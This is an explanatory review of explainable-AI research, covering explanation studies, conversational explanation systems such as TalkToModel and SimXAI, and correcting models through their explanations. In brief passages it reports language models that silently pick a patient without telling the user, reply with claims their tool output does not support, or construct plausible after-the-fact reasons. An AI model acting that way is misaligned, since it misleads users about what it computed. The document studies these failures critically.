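A study of bird identification produced larger effects. Its method takes a photograph that a model labels as one species and finds a second photograph that the model labels as a similar species. It then searches for a small region in each photograph so that replacing the first region with the second pushes the model's prediction towards the second species. The pair of regions forms a visual counterfactual, which shows where the model detects a difference between the two species.

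Participants practised naming birds and received feedback when they chose wrongly. Depending on the version, the feedback included the counterfactual regions, a heatmap or no explanation. Participants then tried to identify birds in new photographs from memory. They averaged 71.09% correct after training without explanations, 74.29% with heatmaps and 78.77% with counterfactuals.

Ferguson and colleagues list this study among the "limited positive effects" of static explanations, but it is weak evidence that those effects are limited. An improvement of nearly eight percentage points is not obviously small, and the counterfactuals were as static as the heatmaps. The comparison suggests that an explanation's content matters, in line with Miller's point about contrasts. The study also measured what people learned about birds, not what they understood about the model. The paper gives no sample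 size or significance test for the three scores.

The team's test of a global explanation bears more directly on understanding a model. The researchers explored a large set of questions, images and answers from a visual question answering system, then wrote four rules by hand:

- The system is almost always right when the answer is a sport, an animal or a location.
- It is almost always wrong when it has to read letters or numbers.
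- On "how many" questions, it is usually right if the answer is two, sometimes right if the answer is one, and usually wrong otherwise.
- In all other cases, people should use their judgement, knowing that the system is right slightly more often than it is wrong.

Workers on Mechanical Turk saw an image and a question and predicted whether the system would answer correctly. The about 200 workers who saw the rules on every screen were correct 63.9% of the time, compared with 61.4% for the about 200 who never saw them. The difference is statistically significant and amounts to one extra correct prediction in every 40.

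This is the team's clearest evidence that a static explanation can help very little. But the study tested only one set of rules for one system, and better rules might have helped more. All participants also learned after each prediction whether they had been right, so those without the rules could have noticed patterns themselves. The researchers had discovered the rules by sorting and browsing thousands of examples, while participants received only the finished list. The study did not test whether participants would have learned more by browsing the examples too.

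### Explanations that people can edit

The EQUAS team changed course partly because of weak results. An earlier version of *Reframing Explanation as an Interactive Medium* adds in its abstract that many other DARPA teams "were getting better results when users interacted with explanations". EQUAS had always included some interaction. According to Gunning and Aha, its original plan was to let users drill down into the evidence behind an answer. The new idea was that a user's response to an explanation should be able to change the system.

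Ferguson and colleagues varied who produces an explanation and who uses it across their seven subprojects, which they classify as follows.

| Subproject | Producer | User |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual images teach people to identify birds | System | Human |
| People mark important image regions to guide a model's training | Human | System |
| Hand-written rules help people predict a system's success | Human | Human |
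| An image generator's internal rules are located and rewritten | System | System |
| A model compares explanations for competing answers | Both | System |
| A navigation system displays possible routes and a person picks one | System | Both |
| A person and a system build a detector for a new type of aircraft | Both | Both |

In several of these subprojects, machines use explanations. HINT, the method for training with marked image regions, made a model rely more on the parts of a picture that people consider relevant. In another, a question answering model retrieved human-written explanations that supported each of its leading answers, scored how well they fitted the image, and used the scores to choose among the answers. This raised the accuracy of two existing models by 4.5 and 1.2 percentage points.

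The image generator comes closest to an explanation that a person can edit. A user selects a pattern, such as a tree, and marks a few places where it should appear, such as the tops of towers. Software finds the matching association in one layer of the network and changes that layer's weights so that trees grow from all towers. Editing can also reveal how a model is organised. In a network that generated faces, changing one rule altered children's faces but not adults', so the network evidently stored some rules separately for the two groups.

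Ferguson and colleagues generalize this idea. Developers start with a static explanation, add controls for editing it, and modify the system so that it acts on the edits. In the diabetes example, a doctor might see a large bar for insulin, know that many of the readings are missing, and shrink the bar to zero. The model would then have to stop relying on insulin. The same method could apply to plans. If a system can predict and explain what it is about to do, a person could change both the plan and the reasons behind it. The researchers call this "deep tasking" and believe that more autonomous systems will need it.

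They describe three stages in how the programme's teams thought about explanation. At first, explanations showed how a system worked. Many teams then began adapting explanations to what users needed to make decisions. In the programme's last year, some treated explanation as a way for a person and a system to maintain common ground, the knowledge and assumptions that partners share. This third approach is the most demanding for the system, which has to keep track of what the person believes.

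Evidence for the proposal itself is thin. In the navigation subproject, a system had to follow written directions through a building. It displayed its five highest-scoring routes, and people picked the one that seemed to fit the directions best. The system scored 60.2% alone and 69.0% with human help on a measure of how closely a route follows the directions. Always picking the best of the five would have scored 84.6%. People improved the result, but they may have been better than the system at understanding directions, and the study doesn't separate that skill from the benefit of seeing an explanation.

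The aircraft subproject went less well. A system learned to detect a new type of aircraft from a single photograph, and Mechanical Turk workers chose which of five features it should treat as strong evidence against a match. They picked a helpful feature 38% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. Their mistakes cancelled most of the benefit, and the detector's F1 score, an accuracy measure from 0 to 1, changed by only 0.006 on average. In a later version, users painted distinctive parts of the aircraft, such as a wing tip, and refined them with further images. People who knew the system seemed to do better than newcomers.

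Ferguson and colleagues call both subprojects formative. Neither compared an interactive explanation with a static version of it, so they suggest how interaction might help but don't establish that it does.

### What practitioners asked for

People who use explanations at work have been much more certain. For *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue* (2022), Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues interviewed 14 doctors who also do research and 12 policy researchers. All 26 regularly used methods such as LIME and SHAP, usually to look at the five to eight features that most influenced a prediction. Eleven understood the technical details of LIME, and none understood how any of the other methods worked.

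All of the practitioners liked that static charts gave them some understanding of a neural network, and 21 liked seeing which features pushed a prediction up or down. But 25 disliked that they could not have a conversation about an explanation, 24 disliked that they could not follow up on it, and 23 wanted to ask their own questions. One called it "extremely frustrating" to receive a single explanation per prediction and have no way to pursue it.

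The interviewers asked an open question about which features explanations should have, and 24 of the 26 interviewees brought up interactive dialogue themselves. Many imagined questioning a model as they would question a colleague about a diagnosis. Most wanted a system that remembers the conversation (23 of 26), answers in real time (21) and doesn't require them to write commands (24). Only 17 wanted the system to choose the explanation method for them. Slack and others later built TalkToModel, which has many of these features.

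These interviews are good evidence that experienced users want dialogue, but they can't show that it would improve anyone's understanding, since the participants were describing a tool they did not yet have. Twenty-four of the practitioners also disliked having no way to tell how accurate an explanation was, the same number that disliked being unable to ask follow-up questions. Dialogue alone would not resolve this complaint, because a conversational system built on an unfaithful attribution method would give them more answers without making those answers more reliable.

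### An unfinished turn

Conversational systems are now common, but research has been slower to change. Mathur and Desai (2026), in *Explanations as Dialogues*, argue that most XAI research still treats explanations as objects to show to people. Even researchers who focus on users' needs mostly study charts, highlighted text and summary panels, and a typical experiment presents an explanation once and measures the reaction. Mathur and Desai add that much of the work on conversational explanation uses conversation only as a new way to deliver the same content. They want researchers to study the whole exchange, including its timing, its tone and what happens when an explanation fails.

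They argue from scenarios based on earlier research, not from a new experiment. In one, a health app tells 72-year-old Margaret to discuss something with her doctor. When she asks why, the app lists her blood pressure, her reports of fatigue and a score for taking her medication. The answer is accurate, but it confuses her and she never mentions it to the doctor. In another, an AI tutor gives a student the same correct explanation three times without detecting that she is misreading which term to isolate. Both systems allow conversation, but neither adapts its explanation to the person's response.

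Another of their scenarios shows how adapting an explanation to the user can mislead. A travel assistant recommends a destination to David and, when he asks why, reminds him that he is travelling with a child and likes the outdoors. David is satisfied, but he cannot tell whether those preferences influenced the recommendation or whether the assistant used them afterwards to construct a plausible reason.

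## How does a person question a model in conversation?

Conversational XAI systems let a person request and discuss explanations of a model in ordinary language. Usually, one part of the system identifies what the user is asking, and another runs an established explanation method, such as SHAP, on the model. David's travel assistant showed no sign of having run such a method to produce its answer.

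### From a question to an answer

Suppose a user is looking at one patient's record in the diabetes data and asks, "What if the glucose was 50?" The system answers in five steps:

1. It interprets the request as a question about a hypothetical change.
2. It chooses a method. Here it needs to run the model again on an altered record, and a chart of feature importance would not help.
3. It fills in the method's arguments, which are the patient, the feature and the new value.
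4. It runs the method on the model.
5. It puts the result into words.

The user then asks, "What if it was 105?" A person would understand that "it" means glucose, but the system has to infer this from the earlier dialogue. *SIMXAI* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where TalkToModel failed to do so. It answered the first question correctly, reporting that the patient would probably not have diabetes. For the second, it left glucose at 50, set BMI to 105, and reported that diabetes was likely. When the researchers replaced TalkToModel's conversational software with their own, called SimXAI, the system set glucose to 105 and still predicted no diabetes.

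TalkToModel made a mistake only in the third step. It ran the model correctly, but on the wrong record, and described the result accurately. The reply listed the values it had used, so an attentive user could have spotted the error, but someone who read only the end of the sentence would have concluded that a glucose level of 105 would make this patient diabetic.

### TalkToModel's grammar and templates

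TalkToModel, which Slack and colleagues published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in July 2023, translates each question into a small programming language. A grammar defines the commands and how they fit together. Commands can select patients, change their values, rank features, find counterfactuals and summarise the model's mistakes. The first glucose question becomes, roughly, `predict(change(patient, glucose, 50))`. Two further commands retrieve the last group of patients or the last operation from the conversation, so a user can ask "what do you predict for them?"

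Commands can be nested, so a short list of them covers a wide range of questions. Slack and colleagues checked the grammar against 31 typical questions that other researchers had drawn from interviews with designers of AI products, and found that it could express 30 of them.

T5, a language model, translates each question into a command. To learn this, it needs examples of questions paired with commands. The researchers wrote an initial set with blanks, such as a question about changing some feature by some amount. Software fills the blanks with names and values from a particular dataset, which typically yields 20,000 to 40,000 training pairs. While T5 writes a command, the software blocks any symbol that the grammar doesn't allow next, so every command can run, although it may still be the wrong one.

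To test the translator, the researchers wrote 50 questions for each of three datasets and paid Mechanical Turk workers to rephrase them. The largest version of T5 produced exactly the right command for 76.8% of the questions about diabetes, 66.4% of those about reoffending and 63.5% of those about credit. It did much worse on questions that needed a combination of commands that the grammar allowed but the training examples didn't include, getting 51.2%, 24.1% and 44.6% right respectively.

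TalkToModel also chooses the explanation method for the user. When someone asks which features matter, it runs LIME with four settings, as well as Kernel SHAP. It then adds random noise to the features that each explanation ranks highest and keeps the explanation whose top features change the prediction most. If two explanations score almost the same, it picks the one that changes less when the patient's record changes slightly.

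In the last step, the system fills in the command's template, a prepared sentence with gaps for the results. No language model writes the reply, so none can add a reason or change a number. The answers therefore matched the computed results, even when the system had computed the answer to the wrong question, as with the BMI of 105.

This approach required new engineering for every dataset. If the columns change, the grammar needs the new names, the software has to generate new training pairs, and T5 needs retraining. Slack and colleagues automated most of this for tables of data, so a hospital with its own records would not have to write questions from scratch. But somebody still had to write the grammar rule, example sentences and template for each new kind of question. Nguyen and colleagues found similar requirements in two other systems of the period, InterroLang and XAgent.

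In the original user study, Slack and colleagues recruited 45 health workers, most of whom had little or no experience of machine learning, and 13 machine learning professionals. Each person answered five questions about a diabetes model with TalkToModel and five with a dashboard. Excluding questions that people marked as impossible to determine, the health workers were right 91.8% of the time with TalkToModel and 66.1% with the dashboard. The professionals scored 100% and 62.5%. But only about half of the professionals said they would be more likely to use TalkToModel in future, and one preferred to look at the data directly.

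### Language models that call explanation tools

Newer systems rely on tool calling. A developer gives a language model a written description of each available function. When a user makes a request, the language model outputs the name of a function and its arguments, and ordinary software runs the function. The language model can already handle varied phrasing, so the developer doesn't have to train it on thousands of sentences about a particular subject, such as glucose.

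*LLMCheckup* (2024) was an intermediate design for explaining language models, in which the model under study also translated the user's requests into calls to interpretability tools. SimXAI uses a separate language model with 8 billion parameters, which the researchers took off the shelf. It works as follows:

1. The language model decides whether the question needs a tool. If not, it answers from its own knowledge.
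2. If a tool is needed, it selects a function.
3. It extracts the function's arguments from the question and the dialogue so far.
4. If an argument is missing, it searches the earlier dialogue. If the argument isn't there either, it asks the user, and it repeats this step until nothing is missing.
5. The software runs the function.
6. The language model writes a reply based on the question, the dialogue and the function's output.

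The earlier dialogue shows which patient "What if it was 105?" is about and that "it" means glucose. If the conversation had opened with that question, SimXAI should have asked what "it" meant.

Nguyen and colleagues based SimXAI's 11 functions on the question bank Slack and colleagues had used. The table pairs each function with an invented question from the diabetes case.

| Function | A question it could answer |
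|---|---|
| `get_prediction` | What does the model predict for this patient? |
| `get_global_explanation` | Which measurements matter most overall? |
| `get_local_explanation` | Why did the model predict diabetes for her? |
| `explain_why_not` | Why didn't it predict "no diabetes"? |
| `explain_how_to_be_that` | What would have to change for it to predict "no diabetes"? |
| `explain_how_to_still_be_this` | What could change without altering the prediction? |
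| `explain_what_if` | What if her glucose was 105? |
| `get_model_performance` | How accurate is the model? |
| `get_data_information` | Which records did the developers use for training? |
| `get_model_information` | What kind of model is it, and where is it weak? |
| `get_output_information` | What does the prediction "diabetes" mean? |

The functions do not specify how to compute an answer. `get_local_explanation` might run SHAP in one system and LIME in another, and SimXAI passes on the result in either case. This makes SimXAI easy to attach to existing software, but it does not check whether the explanation method is good.

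### How often the conversation goes wrong

Nguyen and colleagues tested parsing (choosing the right function), faithfulness to tool output (whether the function's output supports everything in the reply), and contextual coherence (whether the reply properly uses the earlier dialogue when the question depends on it).

| Test | Material | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing | 462 single questions | 86% |
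| Parsing | 26 questions in short dialogues | 88% |
| Parsing | 40 questions in long dialogues about sentiment analysis | 92.5% |
| Parsing | 31 questions in long dialogues about heart rate | 96% |
| Faithfulness to tool output | Sentiment analysis | 93.6% |
| Faithfulness to tool output | Heart rate | 91.5% |
| Contextual coherence | Sentiment analysis | 90.9% |
| Contextual coherence | Heart rate | 94.7% |

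The researchers suggest that parsing improved in longer dialogues because context helped the language model. They may be right, but each row uses different questions, and the sets of dialogues are small. GPT-5.1 wrote the long dialogues and was given the list of 11 functions for some of them, so their questions may fit the functions unusually well.

The parsing score also leaves out arguments, so a system that chose `explain_what_if` but changed BMI when the user meant glucose would count as correct. The coherence scores partly account for such errors, since a reply about the wrong feature would not follow from the dialogue.

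*Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla, 2026) uses a stricter measure, which counts a response as correct only if both the function and its arguments are right. On its benchmark of 343 conversation turns about a heart disease model, six language models, most of them small or inexpensive, scored between 72.0% and 89.8%. On questions that took an argument from an earlier turn, two of them reached 94.7%, while GPT-5.4 mini scored 60.5%. When a user forgot to specify a patient, GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V4 Flash sometimes picked patient 0 or patient 1 without telling the user, which can produce a normal-looking answer about the wrong patient.

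Faithfulness scores of 91.5% and 93.6% mean that roughly one SimXAI reply in 14 contained something the tool's output did not support. Templates rarely produce this kind of error. Barbu and colleagues therefore combine a language model with templates. The language model selects the functions and announces what it is about to do, but templates display the results on the user's screen without passing them to the language model. The language model therefore cannot misreport the results, and the company that runs it does not receive patients' records. However, the language model also cannot detect from an odd result that it chose the wrong patient, or help the user interpret the result.

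*ECHO* (Vanbrabant, Eerlings and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that gives the language model more to do. The system turns the functions in a predictive model's own code into tools and adds some general ones, such as a tool for searching the training data. Three copies of a language model each propose a sequence of tools, and a further call merges the proposals into one plan. Before the plan runs, the user can add, remove or reorder steps, and so use their own knowledge to shape the explanation. In SimXAI, the user has to wait for the answer and ask again.

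The language model can misread a correct tool result. In one of ECHO's case studies, a tool returned the complete structure of a small decision tree for heart disease, and ECHO described in broad terms what would improve one person's prediction. The user then asked what would happen if this person's blood pressure rose to 110. The tree's prediction switched to "not at risk", with 93% certainty. Vanbrabant and colleagues acknowledge that ECHO should have been able to infer this from the structure it already had.

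They propose that users let the system try again until the answer is satisfactory. Nguyen and colleagues object that a user will probably be satisfied by any plausible answer, whether or not it is true of the model. This objection is strong, but it applies less to editing the plan, which changes the computation itself. Vanbrabant and colleagues have not yet tested ECHO with users, so nobody knows how well people would edit its plans.

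### SimXAI's user study

Nguyen and colleagues tested SimXAI with 30 lay participants recruited online. Each participant used, in random order, the original TalkToModel and a version in which SimXAI replaced the grammar, the trained translator and the templates. Both versions used the same diabetes data, predictive model and explanation methods.

With each version, participants answered nine multiple-choice questions across three tasks. They had to find facts about the dataset, look up a patient's measurements, identify the most important feature for a prediction, and say what the model would predict if a value changed. Some questions depended on the one before.

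| Measure | TalkToModel | With SimXAI |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, leaving out "unable to answer" | 59.0% | 92.1% |
| Accuracy, counting "unable to answer" as wrong | 53.3% | 84.1% |
| Turns of conversation | 12.4 | 10.0 |
| Turns per correct answer | 2.70 | 1.32 |
| Minutes of conversation | 7.4 | 5.8 |

Participants selected "unable to answer" 24 times with each version, so SimXAI's advantage came from fewer wrong answers. They also rated SimXAI higher for keeping track of the conversation, at 4.37 out of 5 compared with 3.13 for the original. Twenty-four of the 30 participants preferred SimXAI overall, five preferred the original and one had no preference.

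The study compares two conversational layers, so it cannot show whether conversation works better than a dashboard or written guidance. It also doesn't isolate the effect of tool calling, because SimXAI uses a newer and larger language model than the ones TalkToModel uses for translation. Some of the improvement may come from the newer model's better command of English.

The result also depends on the questions. TalkToModel's users scored 91.8% in Slack and colleagues' original study and 59.0% in Nguyen and colleagues' study, though both used the same dataset and treated unanswered questions the same way. The participants differed, and Slack and colleagues gave theirs a tutorial. But Nguyen and colleagues also deliberately included questions that needed several turns, which TalkToModel handles worst. In the original study, only six of more than 1,000 messages were beyond its conversational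 abilities.

The chat could directly supply what most of the questions required, and participants could consult it while answering. High accuracy shows that they obtained the right information, but the study did not separately test their mental models.

### When the tool itself misleads

A reply can match a tool's output exactly and still give a false impression of the model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model uses only glucose and BMI, and that equal numbers of patients fall into each of four groups. The model gives them these risk scores:

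| | Low BMI | High BMI |
|---|---|---|
| **Normal glucose** | 0 | 0.8 |
| **High glucose** | 0.6 | 0.6 |

A woman with high glucose and high BMI scores 0.6, against an average of 0.5. The expected score is 0.6 given only her glucose and 0.7 given only her BMI. Glucose therefore adds 0.1 if it comes first and subtracts 0.1 if it comes second, which averages to a Shapley value of zero. BMI adds 0.2 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its value is 0.1. The chart attributes the whole difference from the average to BMI, yet the model would give her 0.6 whatever her BMI was, because her glucose is high.

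*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that a feature irrelevant to a prediction can receive a higher Shapley value than a relevant one, and not only in contrived tables. This can happen in functions with yes-or-no inputs and outputs and any number of features. A feature is irrelevant if it appears in none of the smallest sets of feature values that guarantee the prediction. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) gives a decision tree in which the only irrelevant feature has the largest Shapley value.

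SHAP's arithmetic is correct in such cases. It averages over other patients, including those with normal glucose, for whom BMI matters a great deal. But the woman would probably take "BMI raised your score by 0.1" to mean that a lower BMI would reduce it. A template would print that sentence, and SimXAI's test would mark it as faithful to the tool. A what-if question would have given her the right answer, so the choice of method in the second step matters as much as the wording in the last.

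In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people without training in machine learning about a credit model. Four of them read a feature's contribution to the current score as a guide to what would happen if the feature changed. Such misreadings often persisted when a conversational system simply supplied a second, more suitable explanation. The researchers therefore made the system check, before it chooses a method, whether the explanation on the screen can answer the user's question. If it can't, the system first explains why and then runs a method that fits the question.

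### Letting the language model supply the numbers

A developer could ask a language model to explain a prediction directly, without using the tools. Paraschou, Arapakis and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Mind the XAI Gap* with a model that sorts people into two groups by well-being, based on data such as sleep and physical activity. They gave LLaMA 3 and Mistral background on the task and worked examples of explanations, then asked for the important features in new cases. The language models' rankings had a correlation of 0.92 with reference explanations from standard XAI methods, where 1 is perfect agreement. The approach saves time because a single response replaces running the explanation method and rewriting its output for lay readers.

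But the language model imitated explanations of the predictive model without running it. Its success depends on new cases resembling the examples. A correlation between rankings also doesn't show whether the size of each feature's effect is right. *Overlooked and Underutilized* (2026) warns that narratives produced this way can have no basis in the predictive model's logic. Language models handle numbers as pieces of text and tend to bring in associations from training that may not hold in the data at hand. Asked to explain the diabetes network that relies on a quirk in the insulin column, a language model would very likely name glucose, because medical writing links glucose to diabetes.

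Shapley values can mislead too, but they come from a defined calculation that others can repeat, criticise and compare with another method. An invented value has no calculation behind it, so the only way to check it is to run the tool that the developer hoped to avoid.

Tool calling reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. The first step of SimXAI's algorithm lets the language model answer from its own knowledge, which is reasonable when a user asks what BMI stands for. If it answers a question about the predictive model the same way, the user gets an invented explanation. In the benchmark by Barbu and colleagues, the six language models failed to call a tool they needed in 0.3% to 9.6% of cases.

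## How does a person change a model by correcting its explanation?

A conversational system can show a doctor that a diabetes network relies on faulty insulin readings, but she needs another tool to make the network stop using them. In explanatory interactive learning, a person corrects the model's explanations, and software uses the corrections to update the model.

*Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, 2020) describes a network trained to tell horses, cats, birds, buses and dogs apart in photographs. Only the horse photos carried a source tag, a line of text in the bottom left corner, and the network learned to treat the tag as a sign of a horse. Someone who checked only its answers would have seen a correct "horse" each time, but a heatmap showed that the network was relying on the tag.

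### The correction loop

One round of explanatory interactive learning has four steps:

1. Software selects a case, often one about which the model is uncertain.
2. The model predicts a label, and a method such as LIME marks the features behind the prediction.
3. A person corrects the label, the reasons or both.
4. Software retrains the model with the correction, and the next round begins.

*Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso and Kersting, 2019) sets out what the person should do in the third step. If the prediction is wrong, they supply the right label and can ignore the explanation. If both the prediction and the reasons are right, they do nothing. If the prediction is "right for the wrong reasons", as with the tagged horse, they mark the irrelevant feature, in this case the tag. Ordinary active learning, in which software chooses cases for people to label, cannot fix this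 kind of error because the label is already correct.

The idea predates the recent success of neural networks. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2010) compared the rules that software learns from its user to a program that the user needs a way to debug, in *Explanatory Debugging*. Their later prototype, EluciDebug, sorts emails into categories such as work and personal. It shows which words influenced each decision and by how much, and users can add words, remove them or change their importance. *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to personalize interactive machine learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment in which this approach increased participants' understanding of the system by 52% and let them correct its mistakes up to twice as efficiently as people using a traditional learning system. The comparison doesn't separate the benefit of seeing explanations from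 that of having finer controls.

EluciDebug uses a simple classifier that gives each word its own weight. The explanation displays those weights, so editing the explanation changes the model directly. The horse network has no single weight for the source tag, so software has to convert the correction into a form that training can use.

### Turning a correction into new examples

CAIPI, Teso and Kersting's method, converts a person's correction into training data. Suppose a network labels a photo "horse" because of a source tag in the corner. When a person marks the tag as irrelevant, CAIPI makes several copies of the photo, keeps the label "horse", and fills the tagged corner with random pixels or with the same corner of another horse photo. The network then trains on the copies as well. Because the tag doesn't predict the label in the copies, the network has to rely on other features that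 do.

This method works with any kind of model, including sets of decision trees, because it changes only the data. But the copies take up storage, and they teach the network only that a horse photo can lack a tag. The network also needs to learn that a cat photo can have one. Schramowski and colleagues mention an alternative that covers this case, pasting the misleading mark onto images from other classes.

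Teso and Kersting tested the copies on 70,000 small pictures of clothing, adding a grey patch to a corner of each. The patch's shade depended on the type of clothing in the training set and was random in the test set. A network trained without corrections scored 97.8% on the training pictures and 48.2% on the test pictures. Adding one altered copy of each training picture raised test accuracy to 82.1%, and adding five raised it to 85.8%.

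These figures show that training on the copies can make a network ignore a patch. The experiment didn't test the whole loop, because software corrected every training picture and no person had to notice the patch. Adding five copies per picture also makes the training set six times as large.

### Penalising reliance on a feature

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, leave the data alone and change what training minimises. Their method uses the input gradient, which measures how quickly the model's output changes when a feature changes slightly. If a person has marked a feature as irrelevant, training penalises a large gradient for it. The full loss is

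L = −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σⱼ ( Aₙⱼ · ∂/∂xₙⱼ Σₖ log ŷₙₖ )² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

where n counts training examples, k classes and j features. In the first term, which penalises wrong answers, yₙₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise, and ŷₙₖ is the predicted probability. The second term penalises wrong reasons. Aₙⱼ is 1 if somebody has marked feature j of example n as irrelevant and 0 if not, so unmarked features add nothing. The last term is a standard one that keeps the model's weights θ small.

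Suppose a model with two features computes z = x₁ + 3x₂ and predicts "yes" with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). For an example with both features equal to 1, z is 4, so the probability of "yes" is 0.982 and the probability of "no" is 0.018. A person marks the second feature as irrelevant. The gradient of the two summed log probabilities with respect to that feature is

3 × (1 − 2 × 0.982) = −2.89

and its square, the penalty before multiplying by λ₁, is about 8.4. A model with weights of 4 and 0 would also give z = 4 and the same prediction, but its penalty would be zero. The first term cannot distinguish between these two models. The second makes training prefer the one that ignores the marked feature.

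The constant λ₁ sets how much the reasons count relative to the answers. Developers usually choose such constants by checking accuracy on held-out data, but if the held-out horse photos have tags too, a model that uses the tag will score higher. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms are about the same size. If λ₁ is far too high, the model performs no better than chance.

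They tested the penalty on handwritten digits with grey patches like those in the clothing pictures. Their network scored 96% on ordinary test digits. Training on digits with misleading patches reduced its test accuracy to 55%, and penalising the network for using the patches restored it. In Teso and Kersting's clothing test, the penalty gave 85.3% accuracy, almost the same as five copies per picture. The penalty needs no extra storage, but it only works with models whose gradients software can calculate.

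### A biologist corrects a plant-disease network

Schramowski and colleagues applied the penalty to a real scientific problem, detecting a fungal infection in sugar beet leaves. They photographed discs of healthy and infected leaf with a camera that records many wavelengths of light. Their network distinguished the two groups with 99% accuracy, which seemed too good for such a hard task. Heatmaps showed that it often identified infected samples by the nutrient gel under the leaf, even when the leaf had visible disease spots. The gel reflected light differently under infected leaves.

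A plant biologist reviewed the predictions and heatmaps and decided that the background was never a valid reason for a prediction. The researchers marked everything outside the leaf as irrelevant in each image and retrained the network with a version of the penalty that acts on one of its later layers. The new heatmaps stayed on the leaf and often highlighted the disease spots.

The researchers also replaced the background in the test images and measured accuracy again, because a better heatmap doesn't prove that the network now classifies images differently.

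| Test images | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Original background | 99% | 95% |
| Background filled with its average colour | 81% | 87% |
| Background filled with the average colour of whole images | 50% | 82% |

With two classes, guessing would achieve 50%, so the original network did no better than guessing on one of the altered sets, while the corrected one still worked. This is the strongest evidence in these studies that an expert's correction changed how a model behaves.

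The correction reduced accuracy on the original images by four percentage points. In the photo experiment, accuracy fell from 78% to 73% after the network learned to ignore the source tag. Accuracy is likely to fall when the test images contain the same misleading clue, because the model no longer uses a shortcut that worked on them. The method also needs a good alternative to the shortcut. When the researchers used ordinary colour photographs of the leaves, which contain less information about the tissue, none of the settings they tried made the network ignore the background entirely.

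### When the explanation changes but the behaviour doesn't

A person can also mark what a model should use. *Taking a HINT* (Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues, 2019) did this for visual question answering. In an earlier study, people were given a question and a blurred image, and sharpened parts of the image until they could answer. This produced maps of the important regions for about 6% of the training data. HINT ranks image regions by these maps and by the model's gradients, and penalises the model for each pair of regions that the two rankings put in opposite orders. The EQUAS team counted HINT among its subprojects.

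The researchers tested HINT on questions whose usual answers differ between training and testing. For example, the most common answer to "What sport?" might be "tennis" in training but "volleyball" in the test, so a model that has memorised common answers will do badly. HINT raised the accuracy of an existing model from 39.49% to 46.73%. The best previous method for the same model reached 41.17%.

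They also tried the more obvious approach of training the model's attention weights to match the human maps. Attention weights control how much of each image region the network passes to its later layers, and people often read them as an explanation. Accuracy was 39.37%, slightly below the original model's. Earlier work had found that this kind of training makes attention maps look more human, but the later layers can still ignore the information passed to them and rely on previously learned patterns. When the researchers hid regions one at a time to see which affected the answer, the results correlated at only 0.10 with the attention weights, compared with 0.48 for gradients.

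Gradients can also miss a feature that the model relies on, because they describe only small changes. For example, a network might add a fixed bonus to the "horse" score whenever the source tag is brighter than some threshold. If the tag is well above the threshold, making it slightly darker has no effect, so the gradient and the penalty are both zero, even though removing the tag could change the answer. CAIPI's copies would expose this reliance because they replace the tag completely.

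In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) repeated HINT's training with maps that marked the wrong regions and found that HINT's gain had little to do with human knowledge.

| Training | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original model | 40.1% |
| HINT with human maps | 48.2% |
| HINT with inverted maps, which favour irrelevant regions | 48.0% |
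| HINT with random maps | 48.1% |
| No maps, with a penalty on every answer for 1% of the data | 48.9% |

The differences between the three versions of HINT are not statistically significant. Shrestha and colleagues conclude that all of these methods work by making the model fit its training data less closely. Accuracy on the training questions fell from 84.0% to 73.9% with the human maps, so the model relied less on "tennis" being the usual answer, which helps when the test has different answers. On a version of the data where the usual answers stay the same, accuracy fell from 64.4% to 61.3%.

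With the human maps, the model relied on a relevant region more often than with the other maps, but still in only 30% of its correct answers. An increase in accuracy after a correction is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned the correction, unless a meaningless correction does not raise accuracy as much. The sugar beet study is less open to this objection because the researchers altered the background.

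### A supervisor who sees only the good cases

People can correct only the errors they see, and the explanations they see also affect how much they trust the model. Teso and Kersting showed 17 students a simulated system whose predictions improved over five rounds. Without explanations, 35% believed that the system had learned the correct rule. This rose to 65% when the explanations came to show the correct rule and fell to 12% when they did not, although the predictions were the same in all three conditions. Schramowski and colleagues redesigned the study for 106 people and also found that wrong explanations reduced trust in a system that predicted correctly.

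In the usual loop, however, software picks the cases, typically those about which the model is least certain. A network that relies on the source tag will be confident about tagged horses, so the supervisor may never see one. *Toward Machine-Guided, Human-Initiated Explanatory Interactive Learning* (Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso, 2020) calls this problem narrative bias, because the series of cases and explanations forms a narrative about the model that omits its confident mistakes.

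One example uses 941 blue points and 100 red ones, with the red points in 25 clusters on a grid. After about ten labeled examples, a classifier has found a few red clusters and confidently labels everything else blue. Its uncertain points all lie around the clusters it has already found, so the software keeps asking the supervisor about those. The classifier soon does well on these questions, and the supervisor could easily conclude that it works everywhere. In a follow-up experiment, it still missed most of the clusters after 140 questions.

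A remedy called explanatory guided learning lets the person choose the examples. Software summarises the whole model as a short list of rules, usually five to 30, and shows the cases each rule covers. The person looks for a wrong rule and supplies a counterexample, then the software retrains the model and writes a new list. One rule extracted from a hepatitis model predicts death for patients aged about 39 to 48 whose alkaline phosphate is above 73. A doctor could judge such a rule without examining the patients one by one.

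*Machine Guides, Human Supervises* (Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso, 2020) compares this with other ways of choosing examples. It measures narrative bias as the model's F1 score on the cases the supervisor sees minus its F1 score on a separate test set. A positive number means the model looks better than it is. These are the averages for the red and blue points.

| How examples are chosen | F1 on the test set | Narrative bias |
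|---|---|---|
| Software picks the most uncertain | 0.52 | +0.34 |
| Software picks uncertain but typical ones | 0.55 | +0.30 |
| Supervisor alternates between classes, without explanations | 0.47 | +0.06 |
| Supervisor uses the rules | 0.70 | −0.69 |

The figure of −0.69 means that the model got nearly every example the supervisor supplied wrong. The method is meant to work this way, but as a result the supervisor sees an unusually bad sample.

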